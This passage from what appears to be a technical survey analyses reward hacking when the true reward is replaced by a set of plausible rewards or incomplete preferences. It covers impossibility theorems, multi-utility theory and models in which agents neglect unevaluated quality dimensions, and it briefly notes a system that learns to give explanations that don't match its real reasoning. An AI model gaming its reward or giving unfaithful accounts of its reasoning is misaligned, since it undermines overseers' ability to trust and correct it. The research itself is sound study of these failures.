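The first inequality holds because R\* is in the set, and the second because π̂ has the best worst case. So π̂ falls short of π by at most G_R\*(π) − min over R of G_R(π), the largest amount by which any reward in the set understates the improvement from π. If π is the reference policy, this bound is zero, so π̂ is never worse than the reference.

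Zhan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the shortfall is at most proportional to 1/√N for N comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. This holds against any policy whose behavior the comparisons cover, and the constant grows as coverage gets worse. *OPRIDE* (2026) separates two sources of loss when training starts from recorded behavior and then collects comparisons. One falls as the recorded data grow, and the other falls as people make more comparisons. Its method has people compare the pairs of policies on which the remaining rewards differ most.

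Zhan and colleagues say that finding the policy with the best worst-case performance is computationally hard in general. They suggest replacing the strict limit on the set with a penalty for rewards that fit the data poorly.

More data don't always narrow the set of plausible rewards where it matters, as with the weight on citations in the earlier example. A pessimistic policy then keeps giving up the possible gain from adding or removing citations. This seems reasonable until someone asks raters about citations directly.

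The reply also fails if the set contains different people's rewards. If r₁ and r₂ belong to two people, choosing A instead of D lowers the first person's reward by 7 and raises the second person's by 5, and no further answers can remove the first person's loss. Maximin training across groups, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' work, allows this kind of loss to protect the worst-off group.

The proof also assumes that R\* is in the set. If five reward models all overrate longer summaries, training on the lowest of their scores will probably still produce summaries that are too long.

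## Does the lack of a single true reward remove the impossibility result?

Pessimistic training protects people only if the true reward is in the set. When people disagree, or when one person is torn, there may be no true reward. The impossibility theorem of Skalse and colleagues also refers to a true reward. If policies can randomize freely, a non-trivial proxy is either equivalent to that reward or hackable. Without a true reward, the theorem might no longer apply, because it compares the proxy with something that doesn't exist. It might instead become stronger, because the proxy has to be safe for every candidate reward, or weaker, because fewer switches between policies count as mistakes.

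### Dissolved: no second ranking

The argument for dissolving the result has four steps.

1. The theorem compares two complete rankings of policies. A complete ranking puts one of any two policies above the other, or ties them.
2. The proxy provides one ranking, and the true reward has to provide the other.
3. Human values don't provide a complete ranking.
4. The theorem therefore doesn't apply.

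Step 3 is false if one reward is true and we just don't know which. Otherwise it has serious support. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. On this view, better data would not reveal the correct weights, because there are none.

A proxy may still be unsafe even if the theorem doesn't apply to it. The two people in the house, with rewards (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, have no shared ranking. But each has a complete ranking, so the theorem applies to each separately, and the proxy (4, 2, 4) is hackable for both.

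The problem remains even if no individual's values take the form of a reward. Suppose someone is indifferent between a clean attic and a clean kitchen, but would rather toss a coin to decide because that is fair to the people who use the two rooms. No reward function gives this ranking, since the return of a coin toss is always halfway between the returns of its two outcomes. Under the proxy (1, 1, 1), switching from the coin toss to always cleaning the attic and also cleaning the bedroom 1% of the time raises the return from 1 to 1.01. But the person will object to the switch if fairness matters more to them than a 1% chance of a clean bedroom.

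The same reasoning applies to any complete ranking in which small changes to two policies never reverse a strict preference between them. If the proxy ranks two policies equally but the person strictly prefers one, a small change to one of them can make the proxy rank the wrong one higher. To be unhackable, a non-trivial proxy must therefore rank policies as the person does, except that the person may be indifferent between some policies that the proxy ranks one above the other. Replacing the reward function with such a ranking therefore doesn't remove the impossibility, though allowing the ranking to be incomplete might.

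### Strengthened: safe for every candidate

Suppose instead that every reward in the set matters, and that a proxy is safe only if it is unhackable with respect to all of them. As shown earlier, no non-trivial proxy meets this standard if policies can randomize freely and the set contains two non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent. A single true reward would at least qualify as its own proxy, but neither of these two rewards meets the standard.

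If exactly one candidate is true, this argument shows less than it seems to. A proxy equivalent to the true reward is still unhackable, even if nobody knows they are equivalent. We lose the ability to certify a proxy as safe, which matters a great deal in practice but doesn't make any proxy worse.

If the candidates belong to different people, the losses are real, but no decision-maker could meet the standard. A committee choosing between the attic and the kitchen goes against one resident whichever it picks. Failing the standard is therefore no evidence that the proxy contains an error. The standard makes sense if each person has a veto. In that case, developers should probably not train on a single reward but use a rule such as maximin improvement, which never leaves anyone worse off than under the reference policy.

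### Weakened: only unanimous reversals count

Under the remaining answer, one policy is worse than another only if every reward in the set ranks it lower. If the rewards disagree about which of two policies is better, neither counts as worse, so a proxy can rank either one higher without error. A hack therefore has to lower the return under every reward. Apart from one degenerate case, the proxies that avoid such hacks are the weighted sums of the plausible rewards with no negative weights, as shown earlier.

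This definition of "worse" also has a basis outside the study of reward hacking. Decision theorists reached the same rule while studying people who cannot always say which of two options they prefer.

#### Incomplete preferences as sets of utilities

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person whose preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms, including completeness, acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without that axiom. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, characterized incomplete preferences by sets of utility functions, a result known as the expected multi-utility theorem.

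*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2002), an earlier version of that paper, gives the details. Write p ≿ q if lottery p is at least as good as lottery q. The relation must be transitive, and every lottery must be at least as good as itself, but some pairs may have no ranking. There are two further axioms:

- **Independence:** if p ≿ q, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, preserves the ranking.
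- **Continuity:** if pₙ ≿ qₙ for every n, and the two sequences approach p and q, then p ≿ q.

If the set of prizes is a compact metric space, as every finite set is, a preference satisfies both axioms if and only if there is a closed, convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

p ≿ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

For a language model that answers a single prompt, the prizes are responses, the lotteries are policies and the utilities are rewards. A rater with incomplete preferences who satisfies the axioms therefore has a set of rewards, and considers one policy at least as good as another when it is at least as good under every reward in the set. This unanimity requirement follows from the axioms rather than from a choice of voting rule.

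With finitely many responses, the reason is geometric:

1. By independence and continuity, whether p ≿ q depends only on the direction of the difference p − q.
2. If two differences are improvements, so are their sum and any positive multiple of either. The improvements therefore form a convex cone.
3. By continuity, the cone includes its boundary.
4. A closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space contains the directions d with u · d ≥ 0 for some vector u. These vectors are the utilities.

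If the preference is complete and not indifferent between everything, the cone is a half-space and one utility is enough to represent the preference. Occupancy measures also form a convex set, so the same argument applies to longer tasks if the person cares only about how often each action occurs in each state.

Leonetti (2025) showed that a characterization similar to the theorem's fails when the set of prizes is uncountable, answering a question that Dubra and colleagues had left open. Language models with a limit on response length have finitely many responses, so this failure doesn't affect them.

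#### Torn or indifferent

Suppose one person lives in the house, and their incomplete preference corresponds to the set containing (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3). They can't rank a clean attic against a clean kitchen. If they were indifferent, adding a 10% chance of a clean bedroom to the attic would make them prefer the attic. But the attic's returns would then be 3.1 and 1.1, against 1 and 3 for the kitchen, so the two rewards would still rank the options differently and the person still couldn't choose between them.

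Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that when systems let people express uncertainty, they usually treat it as missing information or a near-tie, but the person may be torn between objectives that cannot be traded off. Eckersley uses incomplete rankings to reinterpret impossibility theorems in population ethics. In these theorems, several appealing principles each rank one state of the world against the next, and the rankings together form a cycle. At least two of these comparisons have to stay open, because if only one does, the others still imply a ranking of its two states. The theorems then establish a minimum amount of indecision instead of an impossibility.

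#### Proxies that respect an incomplete preference

According to *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, two sets of utilities represent the same preference exactly when they generate the same closed cone, after adding all constants. Multiplying one reward by ten therefore doesn't change the preference, so the rewards don't need a common scale. The largest set that represents a preference contains every non-negative weighted sum of its members. Apart from the degenerate case and limits of such sums, these sums are exactly the proxies with no unanimous hacks. So all the members of this largest set qualify as proxies here, whereas none would if the proxy had to be unhackable for every candidate.

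Some of these proxies are better than others. An Aumann utility gives one lottery a strictly higher expected value than another whenever the person strictly prefers it, and gives the two equal values whenever the person is indifferent. The proxy (3, 1, 1) is not an Aumann utility. It gives a return of 1 both for always cleaning the bedroom and for cleaning the attic a third of the time, whereas (1, 1, 3) gives 1 and 1/3, and the person prefers the clean bedroom. The sum (4, 2, 4) ranks the bedroom higher, 2 to 1.33.

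The 2002 paper proves that an Aumann utility always exists under the theorem's assumptions, by taking a sequence of utilities from the set and adding them up with shrinking weights. *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* (Gorno, 2017) strengthens the theorem so that every utility in the set is an Aumann utility. In the house example, the mixtures that give both rewards positive weight form such a set.

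No single proxy can represent the person's indecision. Under (4, 2, 4), adding a 10% chance of a clean bedroom to the attic option makes it better than the kitchen, although the person is still undecided. Spizzirri argues on these grounds that keeping several objectives only defers the problem. Eventually the system must pick one policy, which requires an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice, or a human decision every time. This is a good objection to the claim that the chosen policy reflects people's values on disputed pairs, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that the policy can avoid losses everyone would recognize. Eckersley lists ways to act on an unranked pair, including doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but considers none of them ideal.

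Many proxies also remain hackable under the weakened result. Skalse and colleagues warn that a reward for a narrow task is always hackable with respect to a reward for people's broader values. Replacing the broader reward with a set of plausible rewards doesn't necessarily prevent this. For example, the proxy could be (1, 0, 0) and the set could contain (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3). Switching from always cleaning the bedroom to cleaning the attic 10% of the time and nothing otherwise raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.1, but lowers the return from 1 to 0.3 under (3, 1, 1) and from 1 to 0.1 under (1, 1, 3).

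### Which answer applies

The strengthened and weakened answers use the same mathematics. They differ only in whether a switch counts against the proxy when it harms at least one reward in the set or only when it harms all of them. With only one reward, the two standards are identical, so the original theorem doesn't determine which one to use for a larger set. The choice depends on why the set has more than one member.

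| Why there are several rewards | What becomes of the impossibility result |
|---|---|
| One is true, but nobody knows which | It stands, and nobody can certify a safe proxy |
| One person has incomplete preferences | It weakens to unanimous hacks |
| Several people disagree, and someone may decide between them | It weakens for errors, but the proxy still decides who loses |
| Several people disagree, and each has a veto | It strengthens |

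The weakened answer is too lenient if the conflict is due to ignorance, because a developer who calls ignorance "pluralism" would be excusing real errors. Suppose a language model can aim for a correct answer or a short one, and only correctness truly matters. Always aiming for brevity is Pareto optimal, because no other policy does better on one criterion without doing worse on the other. Yet switching from correctness to brevity is a hack. For this reason, Li and colleagues note that Pareto optimality is not enough when we measure the damage against an unknown true reward.

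### Choosing the set

A set of plausible rewards can be so large that requiring unanimity rules out no proxies. The first two people in the house leave 24 of the 28 pairs of deterministic policies undisputed. Adding a third person with the reward (1, 3, 1) reduces this to 19 pairs, and in all of them the preferred policy cleans more rooms. If a fourth person hates the noise and has the reward (−1, −1, −1), every pair is in dispute. This is the degenerate case again, in which no proxy is unanimously hackable.

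Adding a single plausible reward can be enough to remove a particular proxy's unanimous hacks. In the earlier example of correctness and brevity, switching to short guesses was a unanimous hack when the task was easy and the plausible weights on correctness ran from 0.6 to 0.9. The switch is no longer a unanimous hack if we add a reward for brevity alone. Developers could remove all unanimous hacks of any proxy by declaring the proxy itself a plausible true reward.

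A small set of rewards may leave out something that matters. If we consider only the first two people, switching from the bedroom to the attic and kitchen is a clear improvement because it raises both returns from 1 to 4, but it lowers the third person's return from 3 to 2. The omission may also be impossible to notice in advance. In Spizzirri's example, a system is trained to be transparent when transparency just means explaining its reasoning clearly. Later the system learns to write clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers. If every reward in the set favors clear explanations and none requires them to be faithful, the set wrongly counts this change as an improvement.

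We can't solve this by always erring on the side of a larger set, because omitted and spurious members cause different problems:

- **Omitted members** make unanimous improvements unreliable, since the missing person may lose. They don't let through any proxy built as a non-negative weighted sum that would fail with the full set, because a weighted sum of some members is also a weighted sum of all of them, with zero weight on the rest.
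- **Spurious members** leave unanimous improvements reliable, because the switch also has to satisfy everyone who really belongs. But a proxy may now pass the test for unanimous hacks only because it serves a reward that nobody holds.

Developers should therefore include doubtful candidate rewards when verifying an improvement, but leave them out when testing a proxy for unanimous hacks.

The written set can thus be wrong in much the same way as a proxy. For one person with incomplete preferences, there is at least a correct set, because the person's preferences determine the cone of rewards, and we can investigate those preferences by asking which gambles the person would accept. For a group, someone also has to decide whose rewards count, such as whether the neighbors should have a say about the noise, and no number of comparisons can settle that.

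### Other inevitability results

Other work reaches similarly pessimistic conclusions without using hackable pairs. If those arguments also depend on a single true reward, replacing it with a set of plausible true rewards might weaken them too.

#### Attributes missing from the proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which a person values several attributes and the resources for improving them are limited. The proxy rewards only some of these attributes. In the paper's example, a recommender system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement quality.

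Suppose the four values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and none can fall below zero. Optimizing the sum of revenue and engagement raises both to 7.07 and reduces the other two to zero. The total of all four falls from 16 to 14.1.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any given level u. It has two main requirements. The feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which roughly means that going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. And at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough.

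The proof extends from a single true utility function to any finite set of utility functions that each meet its conditions. For each function, the proxy has a highest value among the states with utility of at least u. Reducing an attribute missing from the proxy frees resources that can push the proxy beyond that value. Once the proxy exceeds the highest of these values across the set, every utility function is below u. Everyone whose utility function is in the set then loses, even if they disagree about how to trade off the attributes.

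The unanimity requires everyone to value every attribute, so an advertiser who cares only about revenue would break it. The missing attribute must also be able to fall far enough to leave everyone worse off. It can't in the numerical example, where someone who values revenue and engagement more than about 1.15 times as much as diversity and well-being ends up better off.

One of the remedies depends more heavily on a single utility function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy built on the attributes the person currently values most per unit of resources leads to an improvement at first, provided the robot doesn't waste resources. If people disagree about which attributes those are, there may be no proxy that guarantees this for everyone. Another remedy works for a whole set of utility functions. If the robot can hold all other attributes constant while it raises one, everyone who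 values that attribute benefits.

#### Dimensions that nobody evaluates

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which affect its evaluation. They prove that the agent puts less effort into the dimensions that don't than would be best under one fixed list of positive weights wᵢ, which represents what the developer values.

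The agent's effective weights also depend on those weights. On an unevaluated dimension, the effective weight is (1 − λ)wᵢ, where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly evaluation drives the agent's behavior. On an evaluated dimension, it is (1 − λ)wᵢ plus λ times the evaluation's weight. Unevaluated dimensions therefore have the lowest ratio of effective to true weight, and the proof relies on this ratio.

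Suppose quality is the square root of effort, the developer values formatting and accuracy equally, and only formatting is evaluated. With λ = 0.5 and weights of 1 throughout, the agent's effective weights are 1 for formatting and 0.5 for accuracy. The agent's best effort shares are proportional to the squares of these weights, so it spends 80% of its effort on formatting, although the developer would prefer 50%.

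Someone who values formatting twice as much as accuracy would choose exactly the agent's 80–20 split, so for them there is no distortion. People with any other ratio of weights would prefer a different split. They would all agree that the agent neglects accuracy only if each of them gave accuracy more than half the weight of formatting. With a set of true weights, some distortion therefore remains inevitable for nearly everyone, but they may disagree about its direction.

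Wang and Huang's result about tools depends less on a single true reward because it counts dimensions without weighting them. They assume that the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools, since tools can interact. If each tool and each pair adds one dimension, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Whether the harm also grows depends on the weights, because neglecting a dimension does little harm if nobody values it much.

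#### The information a safe proxy needs

The true reward in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is already uncertain. The paper asks how much information a proxy must contain about it for a highly capable agent to avoid catastrophe, and proves that

bits of information ≥ (1/a) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. V† is the safety threshold. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimizes the best reward function that someone could choose with no information. The KL term measures the difference between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are V† and V̄ + σ̄/2.

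If these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes. According to the paper, real requirements are probably far higher, because describing even one safe outcome might take terabytes.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and have the same distribution, so learning about one outcome gives no information about another. An extension allows the agent to generalize perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but not between groups. The theorem also assumes that there is a single true reward, whatever it turns out to be, and measures safety by the expected value of that reward.

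If several people's rewards each meet these conditions, the bound applies to each person separately. To spare at least one person a catastrophe, the proxy must contain the required number of bits about that person's reward. To spare everyone, it must contain that many bits about each person's reward. These requirements add up if the rewards are independent, but the same bits can count toward several people's requirements if their rewards overlap. The lower bound therefore holds whether the goal is to prevent losses shared by everyone or to prevent every individual loss.

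However, we can't treat the random reward as a random member of a known population. Nearly everyone prefers a working power grid to a blackout, so the two outcomes would have different distributions of rewards, and the theorem would no longer apply.

The paper's warning against pursuing a "fixed" objective is about a fixed proxy. One possible solution is to keep updating the proxy as the agent acts, by collecting feedback on its behavior and asking about outcomes it is unsure of. Spizzirri also sees the main danger in specifications that stop changing, and would extend the warning to a fixed set of principles or rewards. Neither work shows that continual updating would be enough.
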